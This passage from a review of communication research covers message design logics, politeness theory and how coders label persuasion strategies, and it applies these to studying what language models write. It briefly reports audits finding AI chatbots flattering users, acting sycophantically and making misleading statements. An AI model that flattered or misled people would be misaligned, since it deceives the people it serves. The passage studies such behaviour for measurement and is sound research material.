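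Hullman (2004), in *Interpersonal communication motives and message design logic*, found no general advantage for more complex designs. Hullman varied the sender's motive as well as the logic, and the best-rated logic depended on the motive. Hullman also found no consistent difference between conversations meant to achieve something and habitual ones. This weakens one possible defence of the theory, that some motives, such as killing time with a friend, don't create a complex situation. The defence could still hold, because a conversation can have a purpose and still be simple.

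### Objections to the ranking

Part of the preference for rhetorical messages comes from how researchers define the categories. Caughlin and colleagues coded a reply as expressive if it made no attempt at support or cancelled its support with something like blame. They then asked people how helpful, supportive and sensitive the replies were. Ng's rules likewise put insults in the expressive category and keep threats out of the rhetorical one. Unsurprisingly, people dislike insults. The gap between conventional and rhetorical replies is better evidence, because both kinds of reply to the brother or sister had to contain some support.

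The claim about stages of development has less evidence to support it. Testing it directly would require following people as they grow up, which a single survey of adults can't do. Ng's participants also answered a second problem, replying to an unhappy boss. Only 86 of the 177 used the same logic both times, when about 67 would have done so by chance. Of the 36 people who wrote a rhetorical message to Ron, only 6 wrote one to the boss, though the other 30 had presumably not lost the ability to do so. In Singapore the number of rhetorical writers fell from 24 to 8, perhaps because redefining the situation seems presumptuous when the other person is in charge.

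The students' replies about HIV also depended on the situation. When the brother or sister asked them to keep the diagnosis secret, they wrote fewer rhetorical replies and more expressive ones. Caughlin and colleagues suggest that the request may have sounded like distrust. A conventional or expressive message is therefore weak evidence that its writer couldn't have written a rhetorical one.

None of these ratings measures whether a message changed what anyone did. The patients said which messages about medication seemed more effective, but not whether they then took the pills. Ron is fictional, so nobody could observe whether a message got him to finish his background work. Ng makes this point about her own results. Maura Fernandez (2017), in *What Is the Relationship Between Conflict Management and Employee Empowerment?*, looked instead for a benefit to the writers. Among 196 employees,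 those who used the rhetorical logic to handle conflict did not feel more empowered at work.

### The shift request in each logic

The original message to the clinic colleague is close to conventional, since its other sentences all support the request. An expressive version might be:

> I can't believe I'm on again this Saturday. I'm exhausted, and nobody even asked me. You've hardly worked a weekend since Christmas. Somebody else has to do this one.

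This never quite makes a request. Tiredness and resentment connect its parts, and the goal of staying on good terms has disappeared. A shorter conventional version separates the goals, using an apology and a trade to make up for the imposition:

> Could you possibly take my Saturday shift? I'm sorry to ask, because I know weekends are hard for you with the children. I would cover two of yours in January.

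A rhetorical version integrates them:

> You need weekends with the children and I need the odd Saturday off, and the rota suits neither of us. Could we plan our January shifts together? If you took this Saturday, I would cover two of yours, starting with the days that matter most to you. Which ones are they?

The last two versions both acknowledge the colleague's difficulty, ask for the shift and offer two shifts in return, so a coder who counts strategies might give them the same score. But in the conventional version the two shifts return a favour, while in the rhetorical version they are part of a plan that also solves the colleague's problem.

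The rhetorical version isn't always better. A busy colleague might want something they can answer with yes or no. The message is also dishonest if the writer doesn't intend to plan January together, and a reader couldn't tell that from its design.

### Applying the theories to language models

No published study appears to have applied message design logics or goals-plans-action theory to language models. The closest work concerns how models trade one goal against another. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses a task in which a speaker has to describe something bad, such as a cake that deserves one star, while trying to be informative, kind or both. People trying to be both tend to be indirect and say, for example, that the cake was "not amazing". The paper uses the speaker's choice of words to estimate a number, φ, which is higher when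 the speaker gives more weight to being informative relative to being kind.

For people, φ was 0.49 when the goal was to be informative, 0.37 when it was to be kind, and 0.36 when it was both. Language models' choices also shifted when prompts gave them the same goals. These shifts were consistent across model families but more extreme than in people, so a model prompted to be considerate may be more likely than a person to sacrifice one goal for another. But the speaker describes a cake in a few words and has no opportunity to redefine the situation, so we can't use the task to distinguish the conventional logic from the rhetorical one.

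In a fuller test, an assessor would list the goals that a situation raises before reading any messages. They would then score which of those goals each message addresses, whether the writer chooses between them, separates them or integrates them, and whether the parts of the message help or undermine one another. In the original clinic message, for example, sentence 5 makes the colleague responsible for thirty patients, which undermines the concern for the colleague's weekends in sentence 2, but a strategy count would credit the writer for both.

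A single message can't show that a model has any particular assumption about what communication is for. A model can write "we'll get through this together" because that phrase is common in its training text. Even among people, Barbara O'Keefe and Lambert found that the same kind of sentence can come from very different thoughts, and Ng's participants often changed logic from one problem to the next.

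Researchers could learn more by collecting many messages across situations that differ in how strongly the goals conflict, without telling the model which approach to take. Messages that integrated the goals when they conflicted and made plain requests when they didn't would be evidence that the model adapts its message design to the situation. If the model proposed a joint plan every time, even for a small request such as borrowing a stapler, the rhetorical features would look more like a stylistic habit.

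## Politeness theory and the cost of asking

Asking a coworker to take over a Saturday shift is a bigger burden than asking to borrow a stapler, because the shift uses up most of a weekend. A request also creates social pressure, because the person who receives it must either comply or refuse. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, built a theory of polite speech around that pressure. They studied Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in Mexico, and English in England and the United States, and argued that the same principles explain polite speech in every society.

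### Face and five ways of asking

Brown and Levinson took the idea of face from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Face is the public self-image that a person wants others to respect. Its two parts are positive face, the wish to be approved of, and negative face, the wish not to be imposed on. A face-threatening act is an utterance that puts someone's face at risk. Criticising a colleague's rota threatens their positive face, and asking them to work on Saturday threatens their negative face. Speakers can also put their own face at risk, for example by admitting a mistake or committing to two shifts in January.

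In this theory, politeness is an effort to reduce the threat. The table lists a speaker's five options, from least to most protective of the other person's face, with invented versions of the shift request.

| Option | What the speaker does | Version of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Bald, on record | Asks without softening anything | "Take my Saturday shift." |
| Positive politeness | Asks, and shows liking or common ground | "You're brilliant with the Saturday crowd, and we always help each other out. Take this one for me?" |
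| Negative politeness | Asks, and shows reluctance to impose | "I'm sorry to bother you, but could you possibly take my Saturday shift? I'd understand if not." |
| Off record | Hints, so that either person can act as if nobody had asked | "My sister's only in town on Saturday, and I'm on shift all day." |
| Say nothing | Gives up the request | The writer works on Saturday. |

*A New Model of Politeness in Discourse* (Lim, 1988) quotes Brown and Levinson's reasons why people don't always choose the safest option. Protective wording takes effort and makes the message less clear. It may also neglect the other person's wish for approval, and it can make the request seem more serious than it is, as when someone apologises three times before asking for a stapler.

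### Adding up the weight of a request

Brown and Levinson propose that three things determine how threatening an act is:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the act, D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act is in that culture and situation. A speaker should choose a more protective option for a heavier act.

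Suppose each factor runs from 1 to 5. People ask baldly when the weight is 3, use positive politeness from 4 to 7 and negative politeness from 8 to 11, hint when it is 12 or 13, and say nothing above that. These numbers are invented, since the theory gives only the order of the options.

| Request | D | P | R | W | Predicted option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close colleague, lend a pen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Bald |
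| Close colleague, take one Saturday shift | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Positive politeness |
| Senior manager, take one Saturday shift | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | Negative politeness |
| Senior manager, take every Saturday until summer | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 | Off record |

The theory therefore predicts something like the friendly version for the colleague and the apologetic version for the manager, even though the shift is the same. R is 3 in both cases to isolate the effect of the relationship, but in practice a manager who never works weekends might find the request a larger imposition.

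### Politeness tactics as persuasion strategies

If every request threatens face, anyone who tries to gain compliance has to decide whether to soften the threat. Brown and Levinson's positive politeness tactics include offers and promises, gifts, and giving reasons, all of which are also ways to persuade. Their negative politeness tactics include hedging, apologising and making the imposition sound small.

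These lists cover parts of the clinic message that the 16 compliance-gaining strategies left out. Sentence 2, about the colleague's weekends with the children, shows concern for what the colleague wants, which is positive politeness. "Could you possibly", in sentence 3, is a conventional softener. The offer in sentence 4 counts as a promise on the older list, but here it also shows that the writer is willing to cooperate. Giving a reason, as sentence 5 does, is positive politeness too, although mentioning thirty patients makes the request harder to refuse and so probably adds to the threat to negative face. The colleague could therefore find sentence 5 pushy even if a coder correctly marks it as polite.

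In *An investigation of compliance gaining as politeness*, Baxter (1984) tested whether the theory predicts how people say they would seek compliance. Each of 155 people imagined one of eight scenarios, which varied the distance between the person asking and the person asked, their relative power and the size of the request. Participants then rated 32 items based on the politeness strategies, judging how likely they were to use each one and how polite it was.

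People with more power reported being less polite, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, people in close relationships reported using more polite tactics than people in distant ones. Women also reported using more than men. According to Lim, gender predicted politeness about as well as distance did, and better than power or the size of the request, although gender is not in the theory's formula.

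The study had only about 19 people for each of its eight scenarios. It also used ready-made items, which Burleson and colleagues later criticised for encouraging answers that sound nice. People may be especially keen to sound nice when they imagine asking a friend.

### Do polite requests succeed more often?

Whether politeness increases compliance depends on the tactic. In *Say Please*, Firmin, Helmick and colleagues (2004) expected the word "please" to increase compliance. Eight trained callers made requests of 304 American undergraduates, with or without the word, and a larger proportion complied when it was left out (χ² = 6.43, p < 0.05). If the groups were equal in size, that statistic implies a difference of at most about 15 percentage points.

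Telling people that they can refuse a request seems to make them more likely to agree. *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* combines 52 experiments, with 19,528 participants, on adding words such as "but you are free to accept or refuse" to a request. This resembles negative politeness, because the speaker gives the other person a way out. The average standardised effect was g = 0.44, where 0 means no effect. If 30 in 100 people agreed to the plain request, an effect of that size would raise the number to about 49. The effect was stronger face to face. But only seven studies had a low risk of bias, so the true effect could well be smaller.

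Making the imposition smaller also seems to help. *The Legitimization of Paltry Contributions as a Compliance-Gaining Technique* combines 34 results, from 3,181 people, on the effect of telling people that even a tiny contribution is welcome. Compliance rose by a similar amount (r = 0.22). However, this tactic changes the request as well as its wording, because someone who accepts pennies has asked for less. A fundraiser would also need to know how much each person gave.

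"Please" may do worse because of when people use it. *The Magic Word?* (Chalfoun, Rossi and Stivers, 2025) examined about 17 hours of video of everyday conversation in American and British English. Of 1,060 request attempts, 69 (7%) included "please". In 35 of the 69, the other person had already resisted, and in another 23 the request interrupted something they were doing. A listener might therefore hear "please" as a sign that the request is awkward. This explanation fits Firmin and colleagues' result, but they didn't test it.

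The recordings also show why observing who says "please" is a poor way to measure its effect. If people add "please" after someone has resisted, it will tend to appear in requests that were already likely to fail, so it will seem to make requests less successful even if it helps.

### Is the theory universal?

Critics such as Gu and Matsumoto see an Anglo-Western bias in Brown and Levinson's account of face. For example, Japanese speakers use honorifics (forms that show respect) even when they are not asking for anything or criticising anyone. Lim makes a similar point about greetings and thanks in English. In Lim's first experiment, people's politeness varied with power and distance even though nothing they had to say threatened anyone's face.

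Locher (2006), in *Polite behavior*, replies that face is a theoretical concept, so it can be useful even for a language with no expression like "losing face". Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, thinks separating the everyday idea of politeness from the technical one would settle part of the dispute. These replies support the concept of face better than they support the five options, because people everywhere might care about approval and freedom but disagree about whether an apology is more polite than a compliment.

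Norms also differ within one language. According to *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026), "please" is routine in British English, but Americans often avoid it, particularly when one person has more power than the other. British students show deference to lecturers, while Australian students treat them as social equals. A message that suits a manager in London may therefore seem too formal to one in Sydney.

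### Is indirectness the same as politeness?

An indirect request can be rude, although Brown and Levinson rank hints as more polite than open requests. *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies* describes the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's work on English and Polish, with examples such as "Will you bloody well hurry up!", an order in the form of a question. Wierzbicka points out that Polish speakers use questions much less than English speakers do to get people to do things, so a direct request in Polish need not be blunt.

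A direct request can also be considerate. Earlier research that Chalfoun and colleagues review found that people tend to use imperatives when the speaker and listener are already working on the same task. For example, "Pass me the tape" is normal between two people wrapping a parcel.

A hint can also fail to convey the request. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, had a language model rewrite messages from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly on the other team. Two researchers checked whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. Both thought that 12 of 13 rewrites using negative politeness did, but only 1 of 13 off-record rewrites. They often disagreed about whether meaning was kept, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap is large.

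Li and colleagues also replayed the games with the rewritten messages and found that politeness made no difference to how much the other players trusted the speaker. Those players were language models too, so the result may not apply to people. However, people probably wouldn't resent a blunt accusation of being a werewolf in this game either.

Off-record requests can be deliberately ambiguous so that a colleague can ignore a hint without refusing. This works only if the colleague can recognise the hint. If they take "I'm on shift all day" as small talk, they haven't received a request, so the remark can't count as a polite one.

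### Do the three factors simply add up?

Because the formula adds its factors, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. On the invented scale, asking a close colleague to work on Christmas Day might score 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, and asking a new colleague to swap lunch breaks might score 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. The formula predicts the same degree of politeness for both, but most people would probably apologise when asking someone to work on Christmas Day and just be friendly when asking to swap lunch breaks.

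Lim objects that the formula allows for only one kind of threat at a time, when many acts threaten both kinds of face. For example, "Can you do it again, please?" imposes on the listener and also implies that the first attempt wasn't good enough. Lim argues that the two threats can't meaningfully be added, just as a person's weight can't be added to their height.

Protecting one kind of face doesn't make up for attacking the other. In Lim's example, a student apologises profusely to a professor, asks permission to speak, and then calls the professor's view stupid. The student has shown plenty of negative politeness, but the professor will still feel insulted.

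Lim's alternative model has a separate obligation to protect each kind of face, equal to the sum of what the relationship requires and what the particular act threatens. The hearer's power increases both obligations. Distance increases the obligation to avoid imposing but reduces the obligation to show approval, so close friends are obliged to show each other more warmth and less deference. This could explain why Baxter found more politeness in close relationships, if many of the tactics people chose were warm ones. In Lim's second experiment, people used both kinds of politeness when they performed face-threatening acts, and Lim concluded that the results favoured the new model.

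Chalfoun and colleagues' recordings raise a different problem, because "please" was no more common when the listener had higher status, and the difference between large requests (9%) and small ones (6%) was not statistically significant. Its use depended instead on whether the other person had resisted or was busy. "Please" is only one marker of politeness, and only 15 of the requests were between strangers, so the recordings are weak evidence about social distance.

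A defender of the formula could reasonably reply that R already covers interruptions, since interrupting someone makes the imposition larger and Brown and Levinson define R as depending on the situation. But researchers have to set R before seeing the message, because if they could raise it whenever someone was unexpectedly polite, no result could count against the formula.

### Eight face acts

Researchers who analyse conversations by computer often need to label single sentences. *Keeping Up Appearances* (Dutt, Joshi and Rosé, 2020) defines eight face acts for this purpose and uses them to code conversations about donating to charity. Each face act supports (+) or threatens (−) the positive or negative face of the speaker (S) or the hearer (H). The examples below are invented.

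| Face act | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HPos+ | Praises, agrees with or sympathises with the hearer | "You handled the Christmas rota better than anyone." |
| HPos− | Criticises or contradicts the hearer | "You never do your share of weekends." |
| HNeg+ | Makes the request less of an imposition | "Even the morning would help." |
| HNeg− | Imposes on the hearer | "Could you possibly take my Saturday shift?" |
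| SPos+ | Presents themselves, or what they represent, as good | "I've never let this team down." |
| SPos− | Admits a fault or criticises themselves | "I forgot to book the day off, which was stupid of me." |
| SNeg+ | Refuses, or asserts their own freedom | "I'm not giving up my Saturday." |
| SNeg− | Takes on an obligation | "I would cover two of yours in January." |

Researchers do not entirely agree on the definitions. Dutt and colleagues count a compliment as support for the hearer's positive face. Soubki, Choi and Rambow (2024), in *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness*, follow Brown and Levinson and count it as a threat to negative face, because someone who compliments a stranger's smile assumes that the stranger wants the comment. Sentence 1 of the clinic message is therefore face support under the first scheme and a face threat under the second. Coders'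 totals can be compared only if the coders say which scheme they used.

A face act also differs from perceived politeness, which is how polite a message seems to its reader. "Take my Saturday" and "Could you possibly take my Saturday shift?" are both HNeg− because both impose on the hearer, but hardly anyone would find them equally polite. Soubki and colleagues describe the face act as something the speaker does in pursuit of a goal. The speaker then chooses a strategy for doing it, and the reader judges the words in context.

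They compared the two measures across about 1.3 million sentences from Wikipedia editors' discussion pages, using software to label the face acts and score the politeness. Administrators, who can block other users, imposed on people less often than other editors did, but when they did impose, their wording was 3 percentage points less likely to count as polite. Counting only the impositions would have made administrators seem more considerate than other editors. The politeness result fits the theory's claim that powerful people soften their requests less, although the difference is small.

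### Predictions that could test a model's messages

Parts of the theory are definite enough to test whether a language model suits its politeness to the situation. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, have already compared people's politeness with models', and a test of fit could add these predictions:

- The model should soften a request more when the reader has more power or the favour is larger, if everything else stays the same.
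- It should be warmer with close colleagues and more careful about imposing on distant ones. The total amount of politeness is a poor measure here, because Baxter's results contradict the theory's prediction about distance.
- It should protect the kind of face that the message threatens. A message that asks someone to redo their work needs some approval of the first attempt as well as an apology for the trouble.
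- It should not soften small requests heavily, and the reader should always be able to tell what it is asking for.
- It should acknowledge that the reader has already said no or is in the middle of something.

A researcher could test whether a model adjusts its politeness to the situation by giving it eight versions of a request and collecting several messages for each. The versions would vary whether the reader is close or distant, whether the reader has more or less power than the writer, and whether the favour is small or large. A model that apologised equally in all eight would fail the test, even if every message was courteous.

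The formula can't supply the right amount of politeness for each version, because it has no real units. Locher and Watts (2005) argue in *Relational work* that analysts shouldn't predict what is polite at all, partly because much behaviour is merely appropriate, neither polite nor impolite. Instead, people from the community the message is for could rate each version as too blunt, about right or too elaborate for the reader described. They should do this without knowing whether anyone agreed to the request.

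## Coding strategies in text and how far coders agree

A list of strategies can be used for measurement only if different people who apply it to the same text mostly choose the same labels. Researchers first decide how much text to label at a time and whether it can have more than one label. They write a codebook that defines each category and gives examples and rules for borderline cases. Then they train coders on practice texts and measure how often coders who work separately agree.

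### From a taxonomy to a codebook

For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired online workers and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. They collected 1,017 conversations and coded 300. They drafted the codebook from theories of persuasion and ten sample conversations. Four research assistants coded ten conversations separately, discussed their disagreements, revised the categories and practised on five more. Each assistant then coded a share of the rest alone.

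The assistants coded one sentence at a time, because half of the turns (whatever a person typed before the other replied) had more than two sentences with different meanings. Other researchers label whole turns or whole conversations, which changes how common a strategy seems. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) recoded all 1,017 conversations by turn, using a finer taxonomy, in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* Appeals to norms, morality or values appeared in 12.6% of the persuaders' turns but in 72% of the conversations. A reader who compared one study's share of turns with another's share of conversations would therefore be badly misled.

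Coders also need to know how many labels they can use. In the clinic message from earlier sections, sentence 5 (the clinic closes and thirty patients lose their appointments) gives information and may also be meant to cause guilt. If the codebook allows only one label, the coder has to drop one of these. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, an audit of chatbots' replies in everyday conversations, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) asked their coder for up to three strategies per reply. This limit keeps the task manageable, but a reply with six strategies gets the same count as a reply with three.

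### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two coders choose the same label. But coders will agree on some cases by luck, and kappa corrects for this. Suppose that two coders read 100 messages and decide whether each one contains an offer:

| | Coder B says yes | Coder B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A says yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
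| Coder A says no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 messages, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder says yes 30% of the time. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have said yes to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the messages and no to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is how far the coders got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

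kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Researchers usually call a kappa of about 0.5 "moderate" and one above 0.8 "almost perfect". "Moderate" may suggest more agreement than there is. These coders agreed on only half of the 40 messages in which at least one of them saw an offer.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for more than two coders. Researchers who treat one set of labels as correct often report F1 instead, which combines precision (the share of a coder's yeses that are right) with recall (the share of the true yeses that the coder found). If coder B's labels are treated as correct, coder A's precision and recall are both 20/30, so F1 is 0.67.

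### Why rare strategies lower the average

Kappa is unstable for rare strategies, because two coders who nearly always say no will agree on almost everything by chance. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), GPT-4o and a panel of 9 to 11 people coded the same 300 sentences. GPT-4o and the panel's majority agreed about stories and metaphors in 98% of the sentences, but kappa was only 0.24. GPT-4o had marked five sentences as using this strategy and the panel three, with one in common. If GPT-4o had also marked the panel's other two, kappa would have been 0.59.

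The study's eight kappas, including one for "none of these", average 0.51. This average gives stories and metaphors the same weight as rational persuasion, which the panel found in a third of the sentences. A single kappa for all 2,400 yes-or-no decisions is higher, at 0.62, because most of the yeses are for the common strategies.

Poungpeth and colleagues report two figures that differ even more. Two people coded 53 chatbot replies with a taxonomy of 40 strategies, and kappa was 0.60 averaged over categories but 0.85 over all decisions. With so few replies, many of the strategies probably appeared only once or twice, if at all. The higher figure is a reasonable summary of overall agreement, but it is little evidence that the coders agreed on any one rare strategy, such as threats.

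Kappa also fails when a strategy appears in nearly every case. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, a person and a model gave every case the same label for reframing. Chance agreement was therefore 1, which made kappa zero divided by zero. Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by reporting how often each coder said yes.

### Corpora that people coded

The table lists the ten strategies that Wang and colleagues coded and the number of sentences containing each. Of the 4,313 sentences, 1,737 contained no strategy.

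| Strategy | What the persuader does | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record or an objective source | 779 |
| Donation information | Explains how to donate | 362 |
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Tries to arouse empathy, anger or guilt, or tells a story | 237 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for the other person's opinions and expectations | 180 |
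| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether they know the charity | 167 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about relevant experiences | 151 |
| Self-modeling | Says that they will donate themselves | 150 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request | 134 |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or being helped | 91 |

The persuaders had received tips on strategies, with example sentences, so these counts are weak evidence of what people do unprompted. The assistants' agreement (alpha) was above 0.70 for every category, but they reached it on the five practice conversations, which would contain only one or two personal stories at the average rate.

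Wang and colleagues then tested whether each strategy was associated with donating, using data from 252 people. Only donation information was (p < 0.05). However, they point out that people who already want to give are more likely to ask how. They also ran ten tests, and if no strategy mattered, ten independent tests at that threshold would still produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time.

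Petrova and colleagues corrected for this problem in their analysis of the full corpus, in which three language models labeled conversations for 41 strategies. Under each model's labels, donations were about 23 percentage points less common in conversations where the persuader tried to induce guilt. But the models applied the guilt label to 104, 35 and 36 conversations, and all three agreed on only 16. The association between guilt and fewer donations may hold however strictly a coder defines guilt, but it doesn't show that guilt reduces donations, since persuaders may resort to guilt when they are already failing.

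Dutt and colleagues recoded 296 of the conversations for the eight face acts described in the previous section. Two of the researchers revised the codebook five times, using three different conversations each time, and reached a kappa of 0.85. The team then trained a program to label the face acts, and its F1 averaged about 0.6 across the categories. It did worst on rare acts, such as persuaders criticising the other person, which made up about 1% of the data.

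A version of the program that also predicted whether people would agree to donate had an F1 of 0.67, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough to predict how a particular conversation will end. It did not predict whether people actually gave, and Wang and colleagues found 88 people who agreed during the conversation and then gave nothing.

In *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies*, Chen and Yang (2021) combined earlier lists into eight strategies meant to work on more than one website: commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity, scarcity, credibility, evidence and impact. Four research assistants coded loan requests from the lending site Kiva and from one Reddit forum, and requests for free pizza from another. Their average kappa was 0.54 for Kiva, 0.61 for pizza and 0.62 for Reddit loans. Chen and Yang merged each site's rarest strategies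 into "Other", so readers cannot use these labels to check whether emotional requests are more common for pizza than for loans.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, later had models label the eight strategies in arguments that other models had written on debate topics. Evidence, credibility and impact were the most common. This may partly reflect the move from requests to debates, because someone arguing about public policy has little opportunity to offer repayment or say that a loan expires today.

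News propaganda is harder to code because coders have to decide where each example begins and ends as well as what to call it. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) sorts fragments of text into 18 techniques, such as loaded language and name-calling. Four coders worked separately on six articles, and their agreement, on a measure called gamma, was only 0.34 for finding the fragments and 0.31 for finding and labelling them. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), part of a series of competitions for language software, reduced the list to 14 techniques and provided 8,981 labelled fragments from 536 articles, with an average gamma of 0.6.

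The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports that agreement in the original corpus rose to that level only after a third person helped consolidate the labels. The paper applies six of the techniques to articles written by language models. Two people agreed well on whether an article was propaganda at all (kappa 0.85), but the study dropped one technique, "doubt", because agreement on it was low.

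### Models as coders

Coding by hand is slow, so researchers now often have people code a sample and a model code the rest. Jones, Wong and colleagues did this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), using conversations in which an adviser argued for an answer to a quiz question. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares coding between people, between people and a model, and between models. The table includes all three kinds of comparison, which are easy to confuse.

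| Study | Text coded | Whose labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poungpeth and colleagues | 53 chatbot replies | Two people, after discussion | 0.60 averaged over categories, 0.85 over all decisions |
| Poungpeth and colleagues | 65 Reddit comments | Two people, after discussion | 0.91 on both measures |
| Jones and colleagues | 140 advice conversations | Two people | 0.36 for misleading statements, 0.48 to 0.86 for the other 13 categories |
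| *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* | 300 sentences | GPT-4o and a panel's majority | 0.62 over all decisions, 0.24 to 0.79 for single strategies |
| *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* | 100 items | Two people | 0.66 |
| *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* | 100 items | GPT-5.1 and each person | 0.57 and 0.74 |
| *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* | Whole corpus | GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 | 0.82 |
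| Petrova and colleagues | 10,600 turns | Each pair of three models | 0.38 to 0.54 |
| Petrova and colleagues | 3,047 turns | A model and the 2019 human labels | 0.51, using three broad classes |
| *The AI's Poker Face* | Spoken conversations | One person and a model | 0.64 for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) |

GPT-5.1 agreed with one person more than the two people agreed with each other, and with the other person less. This suggests that it coded about as well as another person would have. Its agreement with GLM-5.2 was higher, but this is weaker evidence of good coding, because models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes.

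Models don't always agree with one another, though. Petrova and colleagues had three models from different developers choose from 41 strategies. Agreement between the models rose to 0.44–0.62 when the researchers grouped the strategies into 11 categories, and to 0.66–0.75 for whether a turn contained any persuasion. A study with a few broad categories will therefore tend to report higher agreement than one with many narrow categories, even if its coders are no more careful.

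Some researchers instead ask people whether a model's labels are correct. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, an expert accepted 84 of 100 labels. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, by Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), one of the researchers checked 210 labels and found 88% accurate. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), a study of disputes, three people judged GPT-4o's labels. Their agreement was at least 0.80 for every strategy, measured with a version of kappa that adjusts for uneven categories. These figures are probably higher than separate coding would have produced. If a sentence fits two labels about equally well, a checker can accept whichever one the model chose, but two people coding it separately may choose differently.

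*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) has a better design because it reports agreement among people, among models, and between people and models. Readers can therefore see whether a model disagrees with people more than people disagree with each other. The comparison between people and models used 75 product descriptions set aside for that purpose.

### Should a model code text from its own family?

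Gemini 2.5 Flash coded the replies in the everyday-conversation audit, including its own. Jones and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to code conversations with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to code messages from persuaders that also ran on GPT-4o. A model may fail to detect habits that it shares with the model that wrote the messages. For example, it may classify "What a great question!" as ordinary politeness rather than flattery.

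A model coder's tendency to miss flattery by its own family matters most when researchers compare writers. Suppose two models each flatter users in 40 of 100 conversations. If the coder misses a fifth of the flattery from both, it will count 32 conversations for each, which is too low but still a tie. If it instead misses half of the flattery from the model in its own family, it will count 32 for the other model and 20 for that one, which will wrongly seem less flattering.

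The advice study has some evidence that GPT-5.5 could detect false statements by related models. It flagged some by GPT-5, including several that greatly overstated how tall Mount Everest would be if Earth were the size of a billiard ball. But this doesn't show how many errors GPT-5.5 missed. It agreed with the two human coders about as well as they agreed with each other, but that check covered only conversations with GPT-4.5. Jones and colleagues did not check agreement for GPT-5 or for human persuaders, so their comparisons between people and models are less secure than the kappas suggest.

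In the audit, Poungpeth and colleagues tried three models with two prompts and three settings each, and chose Gemini because it best matched their human coders. Its precision on chatbot replies was only 58%, so about four in ten of its labels appear to be ones neither human coder had chosen. That is a large error rate for an audit that found persuasion in almost every reply. Gemini's accuracy within three guesses was 98% for chatbot replies and 73% for Reddit comments, so its mistakes also depended on who had written the text.

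A model can reasonably help code its own family's text, but it shouldn't be the only coder, especially in a comparison between model families. Researchers could have models from two developers label the same messages, and have people label a sample from every writer without knowing who wrote what. If each model finds less flattery than people do in its own family's messages, but not in the other family's, that is good evidence of bias.

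### Agreement does not make a category valid

Coders can agree perfectly about a category that measures the wrong thing. If a codebook counts every sentence with a number in it as evidence, including "I've asked you 3 times", kappa will be close to 1. Chen and Yang's examples of evidence include "There is a Pizza Hut and a Dominos near me", which is a concrete fact but proves little. Whether frequent use of "evidence" shows that a model argues well therefore depends on how the codebook defines the category.

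Kappa also can't settle whether a compliment supports or threatens the hearer's face, because the coders on each side of that dispute could agree perfectly among themselves.

Some definitions also depend on the reader's reaction, which Daniel O'Keefe warned against. Wang and colleagues define an emotion appeal as "the elicitation of specific emotions", but coders may agree on it only because they were trained to mark sad facts about children. In that case the category measures whether a message contains such facts, regardless of whether they made anyone sad.

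A category can also miss most of what a researcher wants to count. Jones and colleagues used the label "concession" for persuaders who gave up or changed sides. They later noticed that some persuaders had never argued for their assigned answer. The label covered only about a third of these cases. Better agreement between coders wouldn't have helped, because the label was defined for persuaders who abandoned a side, and these persuaders had never taken one.

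Choosing categories because coders agree on them can make a taxonomy less useful. Jones and colleagues started with 50 strategies, kept those that people coded reliably, and grouped 25 of them into 14 categories. They measured agreement on the same 140 conversations they had used to choose the categories, so the kappas are probably a little too high. They still kept misleading statements, which had a kappa of 0.36. Coders have to judge what a true statement will lead the listener to believe, which is much harder than checking whether it is true. Anyone worried about manipulation by AI has good reason to care about such statements, but a taxonomy that kept only the reliable categories would leave them out.

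To test a category's validity, researchers need evidence from outside the coding. For example, they could ask some writers to use a strategy and others to avoid it, and then give the messages to coders who don't know which instructions each writer received. If the coders can't tell the two groups apart, either the writers didn't follow the instructions or the category doesn't capture the strategy. Reading a few of the messages should usually show which.

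## What language models write: set scenarios and audits

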